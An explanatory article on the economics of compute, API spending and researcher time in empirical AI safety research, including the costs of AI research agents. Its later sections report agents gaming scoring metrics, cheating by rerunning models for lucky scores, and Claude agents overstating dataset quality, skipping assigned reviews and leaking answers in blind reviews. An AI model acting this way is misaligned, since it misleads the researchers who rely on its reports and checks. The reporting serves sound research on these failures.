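# Trading compute and API spending for researcher time in empirical AI safety work

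## What do Ethan Perez's research tips say about time and compute?

Empirical AI safety research uses experiments to study how AI models behave. A researcher might test whether a model flatters its users, or train a small model to deceive and then try out methods for catching it. Most of this work uses language models, and it requires both researchers' time and money for computing. Newcomers often hear that they should be more willing to spend money than time.

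People tend to associate that advice with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He leads a team there on AI control (preventing catastrophe even when a model works against its overseers), adversarial robustness and other safety topics, according to MATS, one of two programmes through which he mentors people outside the company. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is an independent nonprofit that pairs researchers with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. The other programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program, began in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 participants. Both programmes pay a stipend and provide a separate compute budget for API calls, rented processors and AI tools.

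Some vocabulary first. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, as opposed to training it. Researchers often do this through API calls: a program sends a request to a model that a company hosts, and the company charges by the token, a short word or part of one. The bill for a simple experiment is therefore roughly

cost = examples × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price),

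with the tokens counted per example. Researchers who want to train a model themselves, or look inside one, usually rent graphics processors (GPUs) and pay by the GPU-hour, one processor for one hour. A sweep is a set of runs of one experiment that differ in a chosen setting. Fine-tuning the same model at four learning rates is a sweep of four runs, and the researcher can start all four at once.

### The 2024 tips

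Perez's February 2024 post *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which he has since edited, describes what he looks for in collaborators and how he works. It covers only highly experimental alignment work on language models and excludes interpretability, the study of a model's internals.

In his rough scoring of a collaborator, Perez gives 70% of the weight to "getting ideas to work quickly", with 45% for implementation speed and 25% for skill at making things work. Driving the project's direction gets 20%. His example of doing really well is a collaborator who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Another sign is that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short to cover all the new results.

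Ethan Perez's research tips discuss compute as part of implementation speed. A strong collaborator designs minimal experiments and so is "rarely compute or experiment-time bottlenecked", especially early in a project. The advice is to make experiments small enough that capacity isn't the limit, not to buy more capacity. Perez also recommends care in choosing first steps, since a single message to a chat model can settle a question much sooner, and for less money, than a large training run or a big set of API calls. He estimates that this care yields at least ten times as much information per unit of time.

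He then gives an order in which to try methods, and allows skipping a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and rewrite the prompt as mistakes show up.
2. Add 1 to 10 hand-picked examples of the desired answer to the prompt.
3. Find a source of labelled data and put as many examples as possible into the prompt.
4. Use best-of-N sampling: draw N answers and keep the one that a classifier or reward model scores highest.
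5. Fine-tune the model on examples, starting with a company's hosted fine-tuning service.
6. Use reinforcement learning, generally as a last resort, because it takes longer, needs more compute and requires more complicated code.

Perez comes closest to trading inference for labour in his advice on best-of-N sampling, though he gives no prices. He calls an N of 8 alright and an N of 100 great, and 100 samples use about 100 times the output tokens of one. The researcher avoids writing training code and running the training, and often gets reward comparable to that from reinforcement learning. Perez also recommends trying best-of-N before any reinforcement learning experiment, because the researcher can quickly see from high-scoring samples whether something is wrong with the reward.

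Perez advises having some experiment running "basically 24/7" during the main phase of a project. If runs take eight hours or more, he recommends keeping machines busy at least half the time. He says frequent runs should take no longer than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and implement the next during the day. He thinks anything longer is almost never worth it.

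To get a run under 16 hours, Perez mostly suggests making it smaller. He recommends a smaller model (his examples, GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA instead of the 65-billion one, are now dated), 1,000 or even 300 test examples instead of the full set, and shorter prompts and outputs. Each change reduces a term in the cost formula above, so it lowers the cost as well as the running time. For example, going from 10,000 examples to 1,000 divides the cost by ten.

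Using fewer examples makes the measurement less precise. For a behaviour that a model shows about half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is roughly 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 2.9 with 300. Perez calls 1,000 "pretty safe" and would not go below 300. He bases this minimum on experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

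### The 2025 workflow post

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (January 2025), by John Hughes and Ethan Perez, presents tools and habits based on the same outlook. Hughes, an independent researcher whom Perez had mentored at MATS, wrote most of it. The post distinguishes two ways of running a project.

De-risk mode is for quickly finding out whether an idea can work at all. The researcher writes throwaway code in a notebook and skips most documentation and code review. Perez does about 75% of his work this way. He used about 50 lines of code to test the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving.

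Extended project mode begins once the idea has held up and the project needs substantial compute or several collaborators. The team then reviews code, saves intermediate results and caches model responses so that it can stop and resume runs. These practices are partly meant to save money, as Hughes and Perez warn that one bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of results.

Parallel runs matter in both modes. The post recommends scripts that take their settings from the command line, so that a researcher can launch many versions at once, and software that queues jobs on a machine with several GPUs or rents new machines for them. It also recommends learning to send many API calls concurrently. The figure people sometimes quote, "thousands of concurrents", comes from a reply in the comments, where a user explains why a lightweight method of handling calls works better than one operating-system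 thread per call.

Hughes and Perez encourage collaborators to use the batch API for overnight experiments. This is a discounted service that returns outputs later, within a stated time limit, and they describe it as cheaper and higher in throughput. Choosing it is nearly the reverse of paying for speed, but it makes sense overnight because a sleeping researcher loses nothing by waiting.

The post weighs money against productivity only in its list of software. It rates a coding assistant at $20 a month as the best value among the tools, and says that an automated software engineer at $500 a month was worth it only for a team that shares it, or for demonstrating misaligned behaviour. These judgements apply to early 2025 subscriptions and don't provide a rule for spending on inference.

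### What Perez has said about spending

Neither post compares the price of a researcher's hour with the price of model inference, and neither recommends spending freely. The advice to buy compute liberally is a conclusion drawn from the two posts and the budgets and habits around them. It may be good advice, but attributing it to the posts requires care.

Perez's most direct statement about money is a 2023 funding request, *4 different projects*, on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. He asked for compute money for 11 full-time collaborators, 8 of them from MATS. One project tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The tests regenerate that reasoning many times, for instance after inserting mistakes at different points, and Perez called compute "a significant bottleneck" for this project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had money to grant through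 the site, wrote that Perez had told him the projects were badly short of compute and API credits. Manifund records two donations of $200,000 each for compute and other expenses. Aschenbrenner expected the first to last a couple of months, or about $9,000 per collaborator per month.

This request is in some tension with the 2024 criterion that a good collaborator is rarely short of compute. The two are consistent if the criterion applies mainly to early experiments, as its wording suggests, and the request to projects that had already found something worth scaling up. Either way, the request shows that Perez thought compute was worth raising a lot of money for, but not what dollar value he would put on an hour of researcher time.

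In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez encourages people to "run tons of experiments" where experiments are quick and informative, and calls a loop of more than a day "pretty rough". He also recalls commissioning test questions from a data-labelling company, where each round took about a week. Frustrated, he spent a weekend getting language models to write the questions instead, and the method yielded hundreds of evaluations. Using inference saved time in this case, but it also replaced paid crowd workers, so it may have saved money too. Perez gives no figures for either side of the trade.

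The explicit advice to "use more compute" comes from a former MATS fellow, Boyd Kane, whose *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) has a section with that title. He describes moving from 2 GPUs for eight hours to 32 for half an hour. Kane's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, and he notes that MATS does not endorse his advice.

### The fellowship budgets

The two programmes implicitly put a price on researcher time and compute through the stipends and compute budgets they provide. The last column below divides the compute budget by the stipend over the same period.

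| Programme and cohort | Compute budget | Stipend | Compute per $1 of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2026 (as announced) | $12,000 for 12 weeks | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $0.80 |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | $8,000 a month | $5,000 a month | $1.60 |
| MATS, Winter 2027 (non-technical) | up to $8,000 a month | $6,400 a month | up to $1.25 |
| MATS, Winter 2027 (technical) | up to $16,000 a month | $6,400 a month | up to $2.50 |
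| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort (2025) | about $10,000 a month | $2,100 a week | about $1.10 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | about $15,000 a month | $3,850 a week | about $0.90 |

The summer, autumn and winter figures come from MATS's calls for applications. Anthropic announced the terms for its programme's first cohort and for 2026. The ratios for the Anthropic programme use monthly stipends of about $9,100 and $16,700, converted from weekly stipends at 52 weeks to 12 months. The programme's first budget also had to cover human data and other research costs, so the compute share was probably somewhat smaller than the table implies.

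Compute's share of the budget has grown sharply at MATS, at least for technical fellows, but has fallen slightly at Anthropic, where the stipend rose by 83% and compute funding by 50%. The programmes expect to spend roughly $1 to $2.50 on compute for each dollar they pay a researcher, and only the announced summer figure is clearly below that range.

The call for applications for summer 2026 promised $12,000 over 12 weeks, or $1,000 a week, which conflicts with a fellow's report. Kane, who attended from January to March 2026, gives the compute budget as $1,000 per fellow per week. According to a later edit to *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, "MATS 10" will have $2,000 a week, to encourage more ambitious projects. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's admissions, identifies cohort 10 as the summer 2026 cohort.

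The most likely explanation is timing. Eric (2025), a MATS staff member, was already advertising the $12,000 on 22 December 2025, before Kane's cohort had started, and MATS seems to have doubled the budget afterwards. The autumn terms fit this, since $8,000 for a four-week month is $2,000 a week. Doubling the budget would also make the summer ratio 1.6, the same as in autumn. Kane's $2,000 is for compute and is not a stipend.

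These budgets are also less fixed than they look in a table. Kane and a teammate asked for another $3,000, and he reports that a few fellows doing reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. MATS, however, summarises the winter benefits as $24,000 of compute, or $8,000 a month, which is half the technical ceiling.

The stipend understates what a fellow's time costs. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the winter stipend as $1,600 a week for 40 hours, or $40 an hour, and lists travel, housing, office space and weekday lunches and dinners separately. Fellows also get a research manager and at least an hour a week with a mentor, whose time is expensive too. Anthropic's stipend comes to about $96 an hour, which excludes mentoring and the shared workspace. If such extras cost MATS as much as the stipend does (an assumption for illustration, since MATS gives no total),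 the technical fellow's ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.25.

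## When does paying for compute save a researcher's time?

Boyd Kane reports much faster progress after switching from 2 GPUs to 32, which cost him almost nothing extra. Early in his time at MATS, he ran sweeps on 2 GPUs from midnight to about 8 a.m. and read the results when he woke up. He then realized that 32 GPUs could do the same computation in 30 minutes. Both options use 16 GPU-hours, so a company that rents GPUs by time charges the same for either.

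Renting more GPUs shortens a sweep because its runs don't depend on each other. If a sweep has 32 runs of half an hour each, two GPUs finish it in eight hours and 32 GPUs finish it in half an hour. A 33rd GPU would be idle. Splitting a single training run across 32 GPUs is harder because the GPUs have to keep exchanging data, so the run usually speeds up by less than 32 times and uses more GPU-hours in total.

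The extra cost of running a sweep in parallel is mostly set-up. Each of Kane's machines took 2 to 6 minutes to download and start his usual software. Across 32 single-GPU machines, that comes to about 1 to 3 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the sweep costs $48 and the set-up adds roughly $3 to $10.

The $3 is a round, illustrative number, but it is close to current prices for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a market price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with the $2.74 customers were paying in completed rentals. Runpod, the company Kane mostly rented from, charges $2.89 for the PCIe version of the H100 and $4.39 for the faster SXM version,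 according to its *GPU Cloud Pricing*. Kane's 16 GPU-hours would cost $46 or $70 there today.

Finding 32 free GPUs can be harder than paying for them. Kane kept his data on a drive in one data centre and could only attach GPUs located there, so he sometimes got fewer than he wanted. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

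### A break-even rule

Neither Kane nor Perez gives a rule for when a faster option is worth its price. A simple one follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Pay when

λ × extra cost < v × hours saved.

Here v is the dollar value of an hour of the researcher's time, and λ (lambda) is the value of a marginal dollar to that researcher. Someone who can move money freely between compute and everything else has a λ of 1. A poorly funded researcher has a higher λ, because each dollar spent on speed is a dollar less for other experiments. A fellow with a separate compute budget can't spend that money on rent, so their λ can be well below 1, at least until the budget runs low. Kane says he used 32 GPUs partly because MATS was paying for compute. The programme may value that money more than its fellows do.

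Kane's experience with Modal gives a worked example. Modal runs a researcher's code on GPUs that it starts and stops automatically. Kane found it about 1.5 times as expensive as Runpod, but he now recommends it as the default because he spends almost no time on infrastructure. On a $48 job the premium is $24. With λ at 1, the service has to save this much of the researcher's time to be worth it:

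| Value of an hour (illustrative) | Equivalent full-time salary | Time the service must save |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $312,000 | about 10 minutes |
| $37 | $77,000 | 39 minutes |
| $20 | $42,000 | 72 minutes |

A researcher at $20 an hour with a λ of 2 would need to save 144 minutes. Someone new to renting GPUs might well save that much on a first sweep, but probably not on the tenth, when the scripts already exist.

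Kane's ratio of 1.5 depends on which card he was comparing. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists the H100 SXM at $0.001192 a second, or $4.29 an hour. That is 1.5 times Runpod's price for the PCIe card, but slightly below Runpod's price for the SXM. Modal also charges separately for processor cores and memory, and 8 cores with 64 GiB would add about $0.89 an hour. Modal may interrupt jobs run at the base price, and guaranteed execution costs three times as much. Runpod doesn't displace a customer's running job. Modal's free plan allows only 10 GPUs at once, so a researcher who wants 32 needs the $250-a-month plan. If the researcher's time is worth $150 an hour, the fee is worth paying if it saves at least 1 hour 40 minutes a month.

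Speed is sometimes much more expensive than this. Another fellow in Kane's cohort always used an AI coding tool in a fast mode that was twice as fast and cost six times as much. If an hour of the tool's work normally costs $5, the fast mode does the same work in half an hour for $30. The researcher pays an extra $25 to save 30 minutes, which makes sense only if their time is worth at least $50 an hour and they would otherwise sit and wait.

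### Which hours count

The rule counts only the hours the researcher saves, not the hours the machine runs. Someone who starts a 16-hour run (Perez's limit for frequent runs) at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. gains nothing by cutting it to 8 hours. During the day, a researcher can often read, write or prepare another experiment while a run finishes, so shortening the run by an hour usually saves less than an hour of work.

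Short runs help mainly because several fit into a day. Suppose each research cycle takes 2 hours of thinking and coding, followed by a run whose result the researcher needs before starting the next cycle. If the run takes 8 hours, the cycle takes 10, and shortening the run to 30 minutes cuts the cycle to 2.5 hours, which is four times faster. Cutting the run by another factor of ten, to 3 minutes, gives a cycle of 2.05 hours and adds only about 20% to the speed. Even instant results would leave the 2 hours of thinking and coding, so the cycle can never be more than five times faster than with the 8-hour run, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

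Shortening runs from half an hour to 3 minutes looks even less useful when working hours are taken into account. A researcher who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and needs two hours of work before each run can start one 8-hour run a day, at 11 a.m., or three half-hour runs, at 11 a.m., 1:30 p.m. and 4 p.m. With 3-minute runs, the researcher can still start only three, because the fourth would start at 5:09 p.m.

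Using more machines also increases the total set-up time. Even if the researcher could divide the work into 320 three-minute pieces, starting 320 machines would take 11 to 32 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for the experiment itself. The job would cost 1.7 to 3 times as much.

A researcher who codes faster has more reason to buy faster runs. If AI coding tools reduce the human part of the cycle from 2 hours to 30 minutes, cutting the run from 8 hours to 30 minutes makes the cycle 8.5 times faster instead of 4 times, and the next tenfold cut makes it about 80% faster instead of 20%.

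### What parallel runs can't buy

When each step depends on the result of the one before, renting more GPUs doesn't let a team run the steps at the same time. For example, a team may have to choose a learning rate before it trains its main model, and train that model before it tests defences on it. Starting the second step before the first has finished is sometimes worth the money. If the first step has four possible outcomes, the team can run the second step for all four and discard the three results it doesn't need. At $48 per run, the three extra runs cost $144. If a researcher's time costs $150 an hour, they have to save nearly an hour of it to be worthwhile.

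More compute doesn't help a researcher choose a better question. Kane's group presented results to its mentors every Thursday, and he sometimes learned there that a full day's work had been hopeless from the start. He also avoided two dead ends through casual conversations with other fellows, who knew that somebody else was already pursuing the idea. With more GPUs, he would only have reached those dead ends sooner. Hughes and Perez list questions to ask before starting an experiment, which take a few minutes and no compute to answer. They include what result the researcher expects, whether learning it would be useful, and whether the design changes too many variables at once.

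A sweep also repeats any bug in its setup. If a dataset has the wrong labels, 32 runs on it produce 32 wrong results, which may agree closely enough to look convincing. Kane made some setup mistakes more than once and had to rerun experiments that were otherwise sound. He mildly regrets not keeping a log of those mistakes.

A short trial run catches the more obvious bugs. Kane checked his code on a single H100 before starting the full set of machines. At the illustrative prices above, a five-minute trial costs 25 cents in rental and $12.50 in waiting time at $150 an hour. A ruined sweep wastes $48 of rental and half an hour of waiting, or $123 in all. The trial is worth doing if it would save about one sweep in ten, and new code probably fails more often than that. A trial won't catch a dataset with the wrong labels unless the researcher also reads some of the data.

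### Keeping the bill under control

Most of the safeguards practitioners recommend take little time. One commenter on the post by Hughes and Perez advises estimating the API cost and training speed in advance, then checking the estimate near the start of the run. A large gap often has a simple cause, such as code running on the wrong processor or a dataset that is too big for a first test. The same commenter suggests arranging a script so that any steps that might crash run as early as possible. If a script spends two minutes preparing text before the first training step fails, the researcher loses two minutes on every attempt to fix it.

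The commenter warns researchers who run models on their own GPUs that a standard text-generation function can be 30 times slower than specialised inference software such as vLLM. Switching to the faster software shortens the run and lowers the bill, whereas renting more GPUs only shortens the run.

Caching each API response to disk limits the cost of a crash. If a job of 10,000 calls fails after 9,000, the researcher pays only for the remaining 1,000. According to Hughes and Perez, this depends on the script producing exactly the same prompts the second time. If the script reshuffles its examples at random, it may not be able to reuse any of the saved responses.

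Hughes and Perez also suggest asking whether to explore one model and one dataset before adding more. Five models and six datasets make 30 combinations, so testing one first costs about a thirtieth as much as testing them all, if the models have similar prices. The researcher can then drop the idea before paying for the other 29.

When nobody is waiting for the results, the batch API is the cheapest way to get the same outputs. Three large providers offer it at half the normal price:

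- Most batches finish within an hour, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, and any requests still unprocessed after 24 hours expire without charge.
- The limit is also 24 hours in OpenAI's *Batch API*. OpenAI cancels unfinished requests at that point, and charges for those it has completed.
- Google's *Batch API* has a 24-hour target, and most jobs take much less.

Anthropic's batch discount can be combined with its discount for prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of text that many requests share. OpenAI gives batches a separate, much higher usage limit, so a very large job might finish sooner as a batch than as ordinary calls.

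Batch processing reverses the break-even rule, since the researcher accepts a delay to save money. Sending Claude Opus 5.5 10,000 examples, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs $140 normally and $70 as a batch at Anthropic's current prices. The $70 saving is worth 28 minutes at $150 an hour, so a researcher who would sit idle for longer than that should pay the full price. Overnight, the researcher isn't waiting for the results, so the batch is the better choice. With only 1,000 examples, the batch saves $7, which is worth less than three minutes of the researcher's time, so the ordinary service is better during the day.

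### When compute costs as much as the researcher

The examples so far involve tens of dollars, and at that scale the researcher's time is usually the larger cost. Reinforcement learning can cost much more, because the model has to generate many attempts at a task for each round of training. The fellows in Kane's cohort who spent more than $40,000 each in three months were doing this kind of work.

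Whether the $40,000 spent on compute is more than the labour cost depends on v. It is more than two and a half times the $15,000 stipend that MATS announced for its next cohort. But at $150 an hour, 12 weeks of 40 hours would cost $72,000, which would make compute the smaller expense, though still a large one.

An older project had a more lopsided ratio of compute cost to researcher time. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, who usually writes about AI safety, took on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test general reasoning. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the worked examples. He solved 50% of the test puzzles, when the previous best on a similarly difficult set was 34%. The work took about six days. It cost around $40,000, partly because of inefficient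 iteration, according to a reply in an online discussion that also mentions six person-days. That cost is plausible, since 8,000 programs for each of 200 puzzles is 1.6 million programs, or at most 2.5 cents each. Six ten-hour days at $150 an hour would be $9,000, less than a quarter of the compute cost.

Greenblatt's results also show how much compute a researcher's thinking can save. Each time he doubled the number of programs the model wrote per puzzle, the share of puzzles solved rose by only about 3 percentage points. He gained 13 points by adding a step in which the model was given the output of its most promising programs and tried to correct the code. Greenblatt estimates that without this step he would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to solve 50% of the puzzles, roughly 12 times as many as he used.

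With bills this large, it can be worth spending researcher time to save money. At $150 an hour, a 10% saving on $40,000 justifies up to about 27 hours of work on efficiency, while a 10% saving on Kane's $48 sweep justifies less than two minutes.

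## Does the price comparison hold when AI agents do the research?

Renting more GPUs shortens the wait for a result, but someone still has to choose the experiment, write the code and interpret the output. AI agents can now do part of that work, so a researcher can also spend money to replace hours of research. Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program report hourly prices for Automated Alignment Researchers (AARs), Anthropic's name for AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments on their own.

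### Weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers the weak model considers good, and the question is whether the stronger model ends up better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans, and the stronger one for future systems that may be much smarter than the people overseeing them.

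The study scores a method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score).

In a hypothetical case where the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reached 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reached 79.4%. The study used Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen 3-4B-Base as the strong model. At half a billion and 4 billion parameters, both are small enough for quick experiments.

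Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent had a place to run code, a forum shared with the others and a server that returned the PGR of any method it submitted. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

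The agents and the researchers differ less in total cost than in hourly price. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours in total, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents therefore cost about as much as the researchers but made much more progress.

Anthropic also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They did much worse when given a prescribed workflow. When free to plan their own work, they ran cheap tests before committing to expensive ones, much as Perez advises people to do.

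Some agents gamed the metric. On maths tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Neither trick helps anyone supervise a stronger model. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

The legitimate methods carried over unevenly to tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suspects the trial was too limited, since it tested one idea with a simple scoring method. It also warns that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and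 datasets they are given.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job. They asked agents to train each of ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a small open model. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia GPU than the H100. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method therefore had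 to improve the model's score on every benchmark to get an overall score above zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of technical safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. This is a weak test of the researchers, because they submitted ideas on paper and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

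A second experiment gives better evidence on whether agents need human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well.

The study also reports a more encouraging result on production models than the April study did. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Both scores come from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, so they may overstate how well it did.

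### What the $22 and the $4 include

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 covers only API inference, whereas Anthropic's $22 covers both tokens and model training. The studies also used different models and experiments, so the two figures don't show that agents became five times cheaper.

The missing GPU cost is probably modest. Training about 150 methods at half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours per failure, spread over 240 agent-hours if all five agents run for the full 48 hours. At an assumed $4 per H200-hour, this adds about $1.25 to each agent-hour, or $4 if every agent keeps a GPU reserved throughout. The total is roughly $5 to $8 per agent-hour, excluding model evaluation. A full run on one failure therefore costs about $1,300 to $1,900, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day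 at $150 an hour.

Neither hourly figure includes the time people spent preparing the experiment. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to about 2,000 items. Assuming two minutes per item, the reading takes 67 hours and costs $10,000 at their rate, slightly more than the inference for all ten runs. Reusing the benchmarks spreads this cost over many runs, but a team with a new question has to pay it before the first run.

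### Cheap hours and large bills

OpenAI's researchers use far more inference than these studies suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures how its staff use coding agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At $150 an hour, that would pay for 16 hours of a person's time, or two working days.

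The bill is large mainly because each researcher runs many agents. Each researcher averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, or about 46 agent-hours. At the median bill of $2,400 a day, that is about $53 per agent-hour, roughly a third of the human rate. The true average is probably higher, because a few people spend much more than the median. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily use of up to $23,000.

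An hour of an agent's work can cost much less than an hour of a researcher's while the total bill for agents exceeds the researcher's pay. A researcher paid $150 an hour earns $1,200 in eight hours. Seven agents at $22 an hour cost slightly more than that over the same eight hours. At $4 an hour, it would take 300 agent-hours to reach $1,200, or more than twelve agents running for 24 hours.

These bills are also growing quickly. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, according to OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The fourfold rise by October fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays, since it runs its own models, but a safety researcher elsewhere would have to pay close to the list price.

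### The cost of checking

Agents that cost more than a researcher's salary can still be worth paying for if they produce enough usable work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

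The success rate determines how much checking a researcher can afford. Suppose a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then has to do the task from scratch. By the same logic as the break-even rule, delegating pays when

agent cost + v × checking time < p × v × task time,

where p is the chance of success and v is again the value of the researcher's hour. The table applies this with v at $150 and agents at $22 an hour, assuming that an agent takes as long as a person would. The last two rows use success rates Udinmwen reports for particular kinds of work, with an assumed length of three hours.

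| Task | Success rate | Expected saving | Agent cost | Affordable checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours, general | 46% | $207 | $66 | 56 minutes |
| Six hours, general | 35% | $315 | $132 | 73 minutes |
| Checking training runs | 79% | $356 | $66 | 116 minutes |
| Complex inference code | 25% | $113 | $66 | 19 minutes |

Cutting the price of inference from $22 an hour to $4 raises the break-even checking time for a three-hour general task only from 56 minutes to 78. Longer tasks are harder to justify, since six hours of work allows only 17 more minutes of checking than three. Treating failures as worthless is sometimes too harsh, because a person can rescue an attempt partway through, though this also takes up the researcher's time. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one such intervention.

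Kane's experience at MATS shows how soon a researcher runs out of time to supervise agents. He settled on two Claude agents working on completely different experiments, sometimes with a third or fourth doing small jobs such as making graphs. When he tried four experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep enough of each one in his head to supervise it. The extra inference cost him almost nothing because he was on a $200-a-month subscription.

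The quality checks Kane's agents ran were not much help. Claude would call a dataset good when Kane could see from reading it that the examples barely showed the behaviour he wanted. When asked to go through 150 responses, it often looked at fewer than 15. When he asked for blind reviews, in which a second agent had to guess what behaviour a dataset contained, Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the filename.

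Kane used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in early 2026, and newer models may need less supervision. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. However, OpenAI's September figures for simultaneous agents included subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of a task, so four agents may all be working on one experiment. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

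Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, checking can lag behind production. OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### When no program can score the result

In both Anthropic studies, the agents had a number to improve. This makes extra attempts valuable even if most fail, because a program can cheaply pick out the best one. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts might make up for agents' weaker sense of which ideas are promising, and it expects evaluation to become the bottleneck in alignment research.

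Many alignment questions have no such number. An agent might propose a new explanation of why models deceive, or argue that a safety test measures the wrong thing, and somebody has to judge whether it is right. If a researcher spent 15 minutes on each of 150 proposals, reading them would take 37.5 hours and cost about $5,600 at $150 an hour. The inference to generate them would cost at most $960 at Chen and colleagues' rate. Twice as many proposals would also take twice as long to read.

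An agent-hour can have negative value if it produces a convincing mistake that a team then builds on. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. They could catch it because they had monitors, hidden test data and a written description of each method, which the agent had to finish before seeing any results. The winning methods made all ten models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but still passed a looser check on general abilities because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise.

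A survey in OpenAI's November report allows a rough estimate of what an agent-hour is worth in ordinary research. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, six people with agents are as good as ten without, so each remaining person's agents replace two-thirds of a colleague, or 5.3 hours of work a day. Dividing that by 46 agent-hours gives about seven minutes of human work per agent-hour, worth $18 at $150 an hour.

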